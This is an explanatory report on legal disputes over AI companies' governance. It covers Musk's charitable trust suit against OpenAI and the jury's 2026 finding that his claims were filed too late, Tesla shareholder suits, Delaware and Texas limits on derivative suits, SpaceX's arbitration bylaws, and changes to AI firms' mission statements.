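Traditionally, donors could not sue to enforce the terms of a gift unless they had kept some right to the money, such as a contract returning it if the charity broke those terms. The 1959 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, excluded a trust's creator from the people who could sue to enforce the trust, but the 2012 edition included them. California's courts had already moved in this direction by 2005, when an appeals court let a donor sue UCLA, which had accepted money for a professorship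 in heart and chest surgery and then failed to hire anyone qualified.

OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the 2012 rule and that Musk was not legally the donor. Most of his money had passed through donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds get an immediate tax deduction, but the charity that sponsors the fund then owns the money, and donors can only recommend where it goes.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She reasoned that the funds had followed Musk's advice, and that barring everyone who gives through an intermediary from suing would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. She also held that California's statute on who can sue a charity covers OpenAI, which incorporated in Delaware but operates mainly in California. OpenAI's argument about the funds was serious, because Musk had to give up control of the money to get his tax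 deduction. A federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind other courts, so other donors may have to argue these points again.

### What Musk gave and what he was told

Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, about 29% of the $133.2 million in charitable contributions OpenAI reported for those years. About a third of his donations paid the rent on OpenAI's offices.

By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more money than donors would provide. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. That September Musk told the other three either to leave and do something on their own or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Brockman sent a similar assurance. But in November Brockman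 wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, but after seeing press coverage he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company.

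### How 26 claims became three

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. He and xAI, which joined as a plaintiff, eventually brought 26 claims, including racketeering, against OpenAI and its leaders. In November 2024 Musk added Microsoft as a defendant.

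Musk also asked the judge to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. In March 2025 she refused, without finding that the restructuring was lawful, but offered a quick trial. Fortune (2025) reports that she thought the case would depend on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, and strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block the conversion if they had.

The judge dismissed many of the claims, including racketeering, and postponed the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims to a second phase. Musk abandoned his contract claim in October 2025. He dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Three claims remained:

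- OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust.
- They had unjustly enriched themselves.
- Microsoft had knowingly helped with the breach.

Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Musk asked for none of this money for himself, but if he had won, OpenAI, a competitor of his company xAI, would have lost its leaders and its corporate structure.

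### Whether there was a binding promise

Under the 2012 *Restatement*, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust that the donor can enforce, but a gift for a specific purpose can. Musk said he had donated on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source, meaning free for others to use and modify.

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes messages from 2015 that Musk's lawyers partly relied on. When Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that they should discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman said he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit in a message to Musk. The lawyers also used Brockman's notes and the 2017 assurances.

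OpenAI's lawyers said the money came without conditions and that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts listed no restricted gifts, and Musk had access to both and did not object. OpenAI's founding certificate committed it only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Witnesses also testified that Musk had been willing to accept a for-profit company if he controlled it.

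In January the judge had thought the evidence close enough to need a trial. She also rejected the idea that a donor's terms must go beyond what the charity already does. For example, someone can give a hospital money specifically for medical research even if the hospital already does research.

Musk's evidence seems good enough to show that he expected OpenAI to stay a nonprofit, but it is weaker on whether this was a condition of his gifts. The 2015 messages are the most relevant because they came before he gave anything, but they are vague. The 2017 assurances are much clearer, but he had already given most of the money, and he gave less than $10 million after he resigned. A condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit also posed a difficulty for Musk, because OpenAI's charity still exists as a nonprofit. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, responded by comparing OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop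 had taken over and sold the Picassos.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge would make the final decision, though she had said she would accept their verdict. She split the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase, and would hear the remedies phase without the jury. The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 on Monday morning, and the remedies hearing started while they were out. Musk's damages expert had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted at 10:23 to say the jury had reached a verdict.

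The jurors unanimously found that Musk had filed his claims too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that timing was the first question on the verdict form and that the jurors answered no others. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had breached it or whether Microsoft had aided a breach. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", which allows a court to refuse relief to someone who has acted badly in the same matter. OpenAI had accused Musk of hiring away its staff to build a rival.

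Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed all three claims from the bench. She promised a brief written ruling and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

### How the deadlines ran

A limitation period is the time a plaintiff has to sue. Musk had three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Under the discovery rule, the period starts when the plaintiff learns, or should have learned, of the wrong. Counting back from the filing dates gives a cut-off for each claim, and The American Bazaar lists the three that applied. A claim was late if Musk knew, or should have known, of the wrong before its cut-off.

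| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit company |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the company |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for the charitable trust claim** |
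| **14 November 2021** | **Cut-off for the claim against Microsoft** |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk files the federal suit |
| November 2024 | Musk adds Microsoft |

Musk said he did not realise what had happened until the $10 billion deal in 2023, which came after all three cut-offs. His claim has some support. When OpenAI announced the for-profit company, Altman told him that investors "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman told him the nonprofit would receive its share only after investors had made more than $250 billion, or that OpenAI was moving nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The 2023 deal also weakened the profit cap. Microsoft could receive up to $60 billion, and that limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025, reaching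 about $149 billion after five increases.

But under the discovery rule, the limitations period can start before a plaintiff knows everything. Musk had seen the draft terms and the announcement, and he testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". His September 2020 remark about Microsoft is probably the most damaging evidence, because he was making much the same complaint as in his lawsuit, eleven months before the earliest cut-off. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can say which of these facts persuaded them. Counting from his withdrawn state suit would not have helped Musk much, since the three-year cut-off would have moved only to February 2021, still after the remark.

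The judge had found enough evidence to try the claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI's leaders commit a breach. The evidence included a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Most of Microsoft's money arrived after the cut-offs, but the claim could not succeed once Musk had lost the right to sue over the breach. The claim also had its own deadline, which the jury found Musk had missed.

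### What the court left open

The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late, and no court has decided whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust. Both sides overstated the result. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "not facts" and that OpenAI is driven by its mission.

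The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* also treats it as an open question whether donors to nonprofit AI labs can challenge a conversion. That is correct as a matter of precedent, but Gonzalez Rogers answered the question for this case when she let Musk go to trial.

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings, so Musk would do better to show that the trial court misapplied the law on when the time limit for suing begins. The claims held over for a second phase could also delay his appeal, since a party normally can't appeal until the trial court has resolved every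 claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

### Did the conversion or the rivalry cause the lawsuit?

Musk first sued ten months before OpenAI published its 2024 restructuring plan, so the plan cannot have triggered the case. His complaint was about what happened between 2019 and 2023. OpenAI's earlier shift to a for-profit structure may still have caused the case, because without a for-profit company, Musk could not have accused anyone of moving a charity's assets into one.

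The other reading is that Musk sued as a wealthy rival with a grievance. Savitt accused him of saving up his claims to use "as a weapon" against a company he could not beat in the market. Timing alone does not show which reading is right. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Microsoft's $10 billion deal followed in January 2023, and Musk founded xAI that same year, so he would have sued at about the same time whether he was a betrayed donor or a jealous competitor.

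Musk would probably have taken OpenAI to court over something even if it had never converted, because his company xAI has brought claims that don't depend on OpenAI's charitable purpose. xAI was a plaintiff even though it never made a charitable donation to OpenAI. It also accused OpenAI of getting a former xAI engineer to steal trade secrets. A judge dismissed that suit in June 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and xAI appealed in July. In September the company, by then called SpaceXAI, was still pursuing antitrust claims in Texas over Apple's use of ChatGPT in the iPhone, as Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reports.

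With the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field. But a donor with mixed motives can still be right about a charity, and few donors without a commercial interest would pay for a three-week trial against OpenAI and Microsoft. The people who gave the other 71% of OpenAI's early donations did not join Musk as plaintiffs.

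State officials fought several Blue Cross conversions without an aggrieved founder like Musk to prompt them, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware won changes to OpenAI's restructuring without joining Musk's case. But when xAI dropped its public benefit status, nobody with the power to object did so publicly. OpenAI's conversion explains what Musk was able to allege, but his rivalry with the company better explains why the case reached a jury. One lawsuit from such an unusual plaintiff is very weak evidence of how often nonprofit conversions lead to litigation.

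### Do deadlines reward concealment?

Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had changed gradually. Leaders who wanted to abandon a charity's purpose could exploit a three-year limit on lawsuits by announcing each step vaguely and waiting. A donor who sued at the first step could show little harm, but one who waited for proof might be too late. To be sure of meeting the deadline after the March 2019 announcement, Musk would have had to sue by March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, when it was far from obvious that a fortune was at stake.

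The argument for a deadline to sue is that other people act on a change once nobody has challenged it. By the time of the trial, Microsoft had invested $13 billion, employees had taken jobs partly for the shares, and the charity held a stake worth about $200 billion. Dismantling the company would have hurt many people who had no part in what the founders told Musk in 2017. Without a deadline, a donor could also wait to see whether the venture succeeded and sue only if it did. If a charity hides a change completely, the discovery rule already keeps the time limit from starting.

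The reply is convincing when applied to private plaintiffs, especially those who want to undo a whole restructuring. It doesn't address cases where a charity discloses enough to arouse suspicion but too little for anyone to judge the harm. California partly addresses these cases by giving its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust. But this helps only if the attorney general wants to sue, and California settled its investigation of OpenAI in 2025.

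A fairer rule might start the time limit for a donor to sue only when the charity has told its major donors and the attorney general, in writing, which assets it is moving and what it will get in return. OpenAI could have sent such a letter in March 2019, and Musk would then have had a much weaker excuse for waiting until 2024 to sue.

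## Investor lawsuits against founders and the rules that limit them

Tesla shareholders sued Elon Musk, who had himself sued OpenAI, over a pay award worth more than $50 billion, and again over his decision to build xAI outside Tesla. He kept the pay, and a Delaware judge dismissed the xAI claims without deciding whether they were true. Meanwhile, Delaware and Texas made such suits harder to bring, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, adopted its own further restrictions.

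### How a derivative suit proceeds

A derivative suit lets a shareholder enforce the company's rights when the directors who would normally decide whether to sue are among the people accused. Shareholders usually start by requesting documents, because judges dismiss complaints based only on suspicion. Michael Perry, one of the Tesla shareholders, asked to inspect the company's records in March 2023, more than a year before he sued. But shareholders cannot get everything they ask for. In June 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court let the advertising company Trade Desk withhold directors' emails about its move to Nevada, according to Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight*.

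The shareholder must then ask the board to sue or convince a judge that asking would be futile, and many suits end at this stage. Under a test Delaware's Supreme Court adopted in 2021, asking is futile if at least half of the directors gained personally from the alleged wrong, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or are too close to someone in either position. On a board of eight, the complaint must give specific facts about at least four directors.

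If the court doesn't dismiss the case, the two sides exchange evidence and a judge tries it without a jury. Any money recovered goes to the company, so the shareholder who sued gains very little. Someone who owns 0.001% of a company and wins $1 billion for it is only $10,000 better off. The lawyers can earn far more, because their fee usually depends on how much the company gains. In practice, they often decide which suits to bring.

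Courts look harder at deals in which a controller has a personal interest because the company may have had nobody bargaining for it. A judge has little reason to second-guess the price Tesla negotiates with an unrelated battery supplier, but when Tesla negotiates with Musk, the directors representing the company may owe him their seats. Under entire fairness review, the defendants in such cases have to prove that the process and the price were fair. Before 2025, Delaware shifted that burden to the shareholder who sued if either a committee of independent directors or an informed vote of the other shareholders had approved the deal. Defendants got the ordinary, deferential test only if they had committed to requiring both approvals before negotiating financial terms.

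### The Musk pay case

In January 2018, Tesla's board offered Musk options on up to 12% of the company's stock, in twelve equal parts. He would earn one part each time Tesla reached both a new market value and a new target for revenue or profit. The market values ran from $100 billion to $650 billion, in steps of $50 billion. In March, shareholders approved the plan with 73% of the votes cast, excluding those of Musk and his brother. Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued in June.

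Tesla has one vote per share, and Musk had only 21.9% of the votes, but the Court of Chancery found in January 2024 that he had controlled his pay deal. He had set the timetable, there was no evidence that the directors had bargained with him over the size of the award, and nobody had compared it with what other chief executives earned. The court also found that Tesla had not told shareholders enough about the directors' ties to Musk, so the shareholder vote did not help the defence. It cancelled the whole award, which was then worth more than $51 billion by Tornetta's estimate.

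Tesla asked its shareholders to vote again that June and sent them a copy of the judgment. Holders of most of the disinterested shares voted for the award a second time. The judge refused to change her decision, partly because the new vote was evidence the defendants had created after losing the trial.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award on 19 December 2025 in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, but said almost nothing about whether he or the directors had done anything wrong. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*, by Bell, Kristy and Grasso, lists the questions the court left open, which make up most of the table below.

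| Question | Court of Chancery | Delaware Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Did Musk control the deal? | Yes | Did not decide |
| Were most of the directors independent of him? | No | Did not decide |
| Did shareholders have full information in 2018? | No | Did not decide |
| Was the award fair to Tesla? | Not proved | Did not decide |
| Did the 2024 vote rescue it? | No | Did not decide |
| Should Musk lose the whole award? | Yes | No |
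| Who had to suggest a smaller remedy? | The directors | The shareholder |
| What did the shareholder's side get? | Cancellation and $345 million in legal fees | $1 and about $54.5 million in legal fees |

The justices wrote that they had "varying views" on liability and agreed only that cancellation was the wrong remedy. They affirmed the judgment in part, which left Tornetta with a nominal win and his lawyers with a fee. Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* gives the lower figure for that fee.

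Commentators disagree about how much of the 2024 judgment survives. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Ruling Mollifies Controllers, Shields Chancery* (2026) notes that the finding about Musk's control is intact. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) argues that Delaware's 2025 amendments would in effect overturn it. Both can be right. The finding still stands in this case, but it will rarely help anyone else because, under the amendments, a person with less than a third of the votes normally cannot be a controller.

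The Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that cancelling a deal means returning both sides to where they started, and Musk could not get back six years of work. The lower court had thought his existing shares rewarded him enough, since a 21.9% stake gains about $11 billion each time Tesla's value rises by $50 billion. The justices replied that those gains were not the pay Tesla had promised him.

That seems right as a matter of contract, but it means an award becomes harder to cancel the longer the executive keeps working during the lawsuit, even if the board should never have granted it. Tornetta sued less than three months after the first vote, but the trial began more than four years later. By then Musk had met nearly all the targets. Shareholders can partly avoid this problem by also asking for other remedies. Tornetta could have sought damages, or pressed his earlier request to cancel only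 the first three parts of the award.

### The Tesla suits over xAI

Musk reacted to the 2024 judgment by promising a vote on moving Tesla to Texas. On 17 April Tesla published the proposal, which included a bylaw requiring shareholders to bring derivative suits in Texas. Three groups of shareholders then sued in Delaware, where Tesla's existing bylaws still required them to sue. Perry's suit, filed on 24 May, was about insider trading. The other two were partly or wholly about xAI.

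Rhode Island's public pension fund sued on 10 June, alleging that Musk had taken a corporate opportunity, meaning a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla, by founding xAI. The fund also accused him of hiring Tesla employees to work for xAI and Twitter. On 13 June the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individuals made similar claims about xAI. They also alleged that Musk had diverted microchips from Tesla to X and xAI, and had used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. In both suits, the plaintiffs accused Tesla's other directors of failing to supervise him.

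The claim that Musk took a business opportunity belonging to Tesla could have been worth the most. If directors take a business that belongs to their company, a court can order them to hand over the profits or the business itself, and SpaceX's purchase valued xAI at about $250 billion. Claims over staff, chips and data would be easier to price, since Tesla could estimate the cost of replacing them. Even a complete victory would only have moved value from Musk to Tesla. None of these claims concerned xAI's stated public purpose, which xAI had already dropped by the time the pension funds sued.

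Hours after the third suit was filed, holders of 63% of Tesla's shares approved the move to Texas and the new bylaw. The defendants asked the court to enforce the bylaw. Before the court ruled, Musk accused the chief judge, Kathaleen McCormick, of bias over a LinkedIn post about another of his cases, and she stepped aside. She chose a replacement by drawing Scrabble tiles from a bag, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). The new judge, Bonnie David, dismissed all three suits on 13 April 2026.

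The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) rejected the argument that the bylaws in force when a suit is filed should decide which court hears it. The court reasoned that people who buy shares know the bylaws may change, so they have no permanent right to a particular court. Courts in California and Massachusetts had also enforced bylaws that companies adopted after shareholders sued. Delaware forbids its own corporations from keeping such suits out of Delaware courts, but Tesla was a Texas corporation by the time its bylaw on where shareholders could sue took effect.

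The shareholders also said that Tesla had misled voters about the move. David answered that they had not accused Tesla of misleading anyone about the bylaw itself, and she declined to weigh Texas law against Delaware's. She stressed that Tesla had announced the bylaw before anyone sued and adopted it before the defendants appeared in court. She did not decide whether the shareholders should first have asked the board to sue.

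The ruling is reasonable on these facts, but the shareholder vote supports it less than David suggests. Shareholders voted on the move and the bylaw together, so anyone who wanted Tesla in Texas for other reasons had to accept the bylaw too.

Jessica Erickson, a law professor at the University of Richmond, worries in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) that other companies will use the ruling to avoid lawsuits. She said a company facing a damaging request for records could quickly move to another state before anyone sued. Lawrence Hamermesh of Widener University replied that judges can refuse to enforce a bylaw when a company is trying to manipulate the process, and that Tesla moved because Musk was angry about his pay. Hamermesh is probably right about Tesla's motive, but another company's motive may be much harder to prove.

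Tesla shareholders appealed the dismissal of their suit to Delaware's Supreme Court on 13 May 2026 (Price, 2026, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*). Unless the court reverses the dismissal, they would have to start again in Texas, under rules that did not exist when they first sued.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Delaware's legislators passed Senate Bill 21 in March 2025, fourteen months after the first pay judgment. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the law for the state, explains that officials feared companies would leave and stop paying franchise taxes, which Delaware charges each year to companies incorporated there.

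The law's safe harbour requires approval from either an independent committee or the disinterested shareholders, though deals that take a company private still need both. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026), a defendant who qualifies is protected from damages and from an order to undo the deal. The law also makes it harder to argue that a listed company's directors are too close to its controller.

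Suppose a controller sells a private business to the listed company for $10 billion, and a committee of independent directors approves the price after taking advice. Before the change, a shareholder who thought the business was worth $6 billion could sue and try to prove at trial that the price was unfair. Now the shareholder first has to show that the committee was conflicted, badly informed or careless. If it was none of these, the shareholder loses even if the price was too high.

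Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the law in a lawsuit over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, he argued that legislators could not limit the Court of Chancery's traditional power to do justice between the parties or eliminate existing claims. Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026.

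The amendments apply to past deals too, except where someone had sued by 17 February 2025. The Tesla shareholders who sued over xAI met that deadline. If they have to file new suits in Texas, the defendants may argue that the exception no longer covers the shareholders' claims, although Tesla accepts that Delaware law governs what happened before its move.

Delaware courts still sometimes stop founders from strengthening their control. By November 2026, the Court of Chancery had blocked a stock plan meant to keep the founders of Cloudflare, an internet security company, in control. It had also scheduled a January hearing on Meta's plan to issue non-voting shares (Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*). Meta's investors say the plan would let Mark Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock and stay in charge.

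### What 3% of SpaceX costs

Texas went further in 2025 by letting listed companies restrict derivative suits to shareholders who own a minimum stake, which the company can set as high as 3%. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the minimum. SpaceX's offering price valued the company at $1.77 trillion, so a 3% stake was worth about $53 billion.

Shareholders needed roughly 392 million SpaceX shares between them to sue. The company's $75 billion offering came to about 556 million shares, before the banks' extra shares, so the holders of about 70% of those shares would have had to join the suit. By comparison, the minimum for a suit over the mission of a listed Delaware public benefit corporation is $2 million worth of shares.

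The threshold could also end the xAI litigation. Bloomberg Law reports that only Musk owns enough of Tesla to meet it, though fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock also hold enough across their funds. Those managers almost never bring derivative suits. Nobody knows whether the threshold would apply to claims about events before Tesla's move. If a Texas judge treats it as a rule of procedure, the shareholders would have to meet it. If the judge treats it as substantive law, Delaware's rules would apply instead, and Delaware has no such minimum for ordinary corporations.

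Christine Hurt of Southern Methodist University points out that Texas did not propose the threshold until almost a year after the shareholders sued. David's ruling relied heavily on the shareholders' ability to foresee the new bylaw. They had no such warning about the threshold, so applying it to them would be unfair.

### Arbitration at SpaceX

In arbitration, private decision-makers replace a judge and usually hold closed hearings. For decades the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept American companies from going public with bylaws that forced shareholders into arbitration. It ended this practice in September 2025, leaving courts to decide whether such bylaws are valid. SpaceX was the first major company to use the new policy.

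SpaceX's bylaws require most disputes with the company, its directors or Musk to go first to the Texas Business Court, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by a law firm that designs arbitration programmes for companies. Arbitration begins only if a court issues a final ruling that the dispute does not belong in the Business Court. If arbitration is unavailable too, the case goes to an ordinary court in Houston.

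National Law Review, by contrast, calls arbitration mandatory for federal securities claims. That may be true in practice for the most common kind, which are brought under the Securities Exchange Act, the law behind most investor fraud suits. Only federal courts can hear these claims, so the Texas court would have to refuse them. An investor could therefore spend months in litigation just to establish that the case belongs in arbitration.

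The ban on class actions may matter more, because it applies wherever the case ends up. If a false statement cost 100,000 investors $2,000 each, their combined loss of $200 million would be enough to attract good lawyers and pay for expert evidence. Hardly anyone would spend $200,000 to recover $2,000 alone. Shareholders can still bring derivative suits, but only if they hold at least 3% of the company.

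Courts may not enforce all of this. Companies often ban class actions in arbitration agreements, and the US Supreme Court has generally allowed it. SpaceX's ban also applies in ordinary courts, and the few judges who have considered such bans have disagreed about whether to enforce them. Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange may also argue that they never agreed to the bylaws.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. Delaware responded to the SEC's change by banning bylaws that require arbitration of internal corporate claims, but a company could challenge the ban by arguing that federal arbitration law overrides it.

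### Whether the limits are justified

People who want to limit these suits often point to the pay case, in which one shareholder nearly got an award cancelled that other shareholders had approved twice. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting Musk, called the final ruling a victory for shareholder democracy in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Shareholder Democracy in Musk Salary Dispute* (2025). Gibson Dunn complains about law firms that challenge executives' pay "as a matter of course". Companies may settle even weak cases because a trial is expensive and takes up directors' time, and all shareholders bear the cost.

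The argument that the shareholders' vote should be respected depends on shareholders having the facts, and the Court of Chancery found that in 2018 they did not. The second vote supports Musk better, because shareholders could read the court's full judgment before voting. But by then Musk had done the work and Tesla's value had risen sharply, so they were deciding a different question than in 2018.

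Legal fees are a problem, but courts can cut them without preventing shareholders from suing. The Delaware Supreme Court reduced the fee in the pay case by more than four-fifths. In a separate case about Tesla directors' pay, it reversed another fee award because the lower court had overstated the benefit to the company (Mealey's, *Delaware High Court Reverses Fee Award In Tesla Excess Compensation Action*, 2026).

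Critics worry about the combined effect of SpaceX's rules. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, warned before the listing that investors would lose "seemingly all of the accountability mechanisms" of the past half-century. Musk already decides shareholder votes, so lawsuits were one of the few checks left. National Law Review makes a similar point but accepts that each rule is lawful on its own.

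Delaware's approach is easier to defend than Texas's. A founder who wants Delaware's safe harbour has to let independent directors or other shareholders examine the deal, which may prevent some bad deals. The Texas threshold depends only on how much stock the plaintiff owns, so it blocks strong and weak claims alike and gives the founder no reason to behave better. A minimum holding of a few million dollars would discourage people who buy a handful of shares to sue, but still allow pension funds like Rhode Island's to bring a case.

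### How common these lawsuits are

No official count covers every kind of governance suit, but there are good figures for securities class actions. *Securities Class Action Filings* (Cornerstone Research, 2026) counts those related to AI, using a database that Cornerstone runs with Stanford Law School.

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
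| 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Cornerstone Research's statement that 2026 is on pace for 30 of these suits assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. In 2025, investors filed 12 in the first half and four in the second, according to Cornerstone's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*. Doubling the first-half count would have predicted 24 for that year, 50% more than the actual total of 16. Some of the longer-term rise probably reflects the growing number of companies that sell AI or say they use it.

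AI-related suits made up 13% of the main group of cases in the first half of 2026, but accounted for $385 billion (73%) of the $529 billion fall in market value when the alleged truth came out. These figures do not estimate damages, because share prices also fall for reasons unrelated to any fraud.

Cornerstone's counts provide very little information about the leading AI developers, because SpaceX listed less than three weeks before the period ended and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed. All 15 suits alleged securities fraud, and seven concerned companies that develop AI models or tools. Cornerstone does not record how many were about who controlled a company. Even a successful fraud case against a founder may be unrelated to control. In March 2026, for example, a jury found Musk liable for misleading investors about fake accounts on Twitter.

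The next table sorts 30 prominent suits and investigations that began before February 2026, to estimate how many of the developers' own cases concern governance. The proportions are rough because the table covers only a selection of cases.

| Type | Suits and investigations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Musk's charitable trust suit; California's and Delaware's reviews of OpenAI's restructuring; the Tesla shareholders' claims over xAI | 4 |
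| Copyright and data | Twelve suits against OpenAI that a federal panel combined in 2025; suits against Anthropic by authors, music publishers and Reddit | 15 |
| Harm to people | Eight suits in 2025 over suicides and mental health crises among ChatGPT users; California's investigation of sexualised images from xAI's Grok | 9 |
| Competition and trade secrets | xAI's two suits against OpenAI | 2 |

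Four of the 30 cases in the table, or about 13%, concern governance. The true share is probably lower, because the table includes the best-known governance cases but omits many smaller copyright and injury claims. Musk is a plaintiff in one of the four and a defendant in another. None of the four concerns Anthropic, but until November 2026 its shareholders had to hold billions of dollars of stock to sue over its mission.

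Anthropic's listing removed that obstacle, while SpaceX's bylaws still restrict class actions and derivative suits. Anthropic may therefore face more investor suits than SpaceX, even if its managers behave better.

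## Whether AI companies have drifted and whether structure predicts it

A company can drift far from its mission without being sued, so what AI companies have promised and done is a better measure of drift than lawsuits. A company may be drifting if it removes something important from its mission statement, weakens its safety commitments, cuts staff or funding for safety work, or repeatedly chooses revenue when the mission becomes expensive. Conduct under financial pressure is the best evidence, because a company can rewrite a promise without changing its behavior.

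OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all given up promises, though Anthropic has also turned down money to keep a promise. xAI had less to abandon because it promised very little.

### New wording for old missions

American charities describe their mission in a yearly tax return, and the Internal Revenue Service can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

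| Filing for | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Dropped the aim to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" |
| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Would now build safe AI itself, where it had wanted to "help the world build" it |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except a mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

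The removal of "safely" in 2024 got the most attention, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI began to care less about safety that year. The word had appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although older versions did mention "safe" AI technology. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) wrongly reported that "safely" had been in every previous filing. (Gioino's list also shows six versions, and therefore five changes, not six.) In 2023, Helen Toner had already used almost the same words as the 2024 statement to explain why OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman.

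Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who first noticed the change, wrote that it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. OpenAI's agreement with California partly addresses this concern because it lets the Foundation's safety committee stop a release.

Two other deletions matter more. OpenAI dropped the aim of sharing plans and capabilities openly from its filing for 2018, and has since kept its leading models closed. The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" stayed in until the filing for 2023, four years after OpenAI started taking investors' money. OpenAI has clearly drifted from what it first said about openness and profit.

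In February 2025, Google deleted a section of its principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It had published the principles after employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to identify targets. The section was headed "AI applications we will not pursue" (Bicheno, 2025, *If you don't like Google's AI principles, well, it has others*). The replacement promises "responsible development and deployment" with "appropriate human oversight" (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*).

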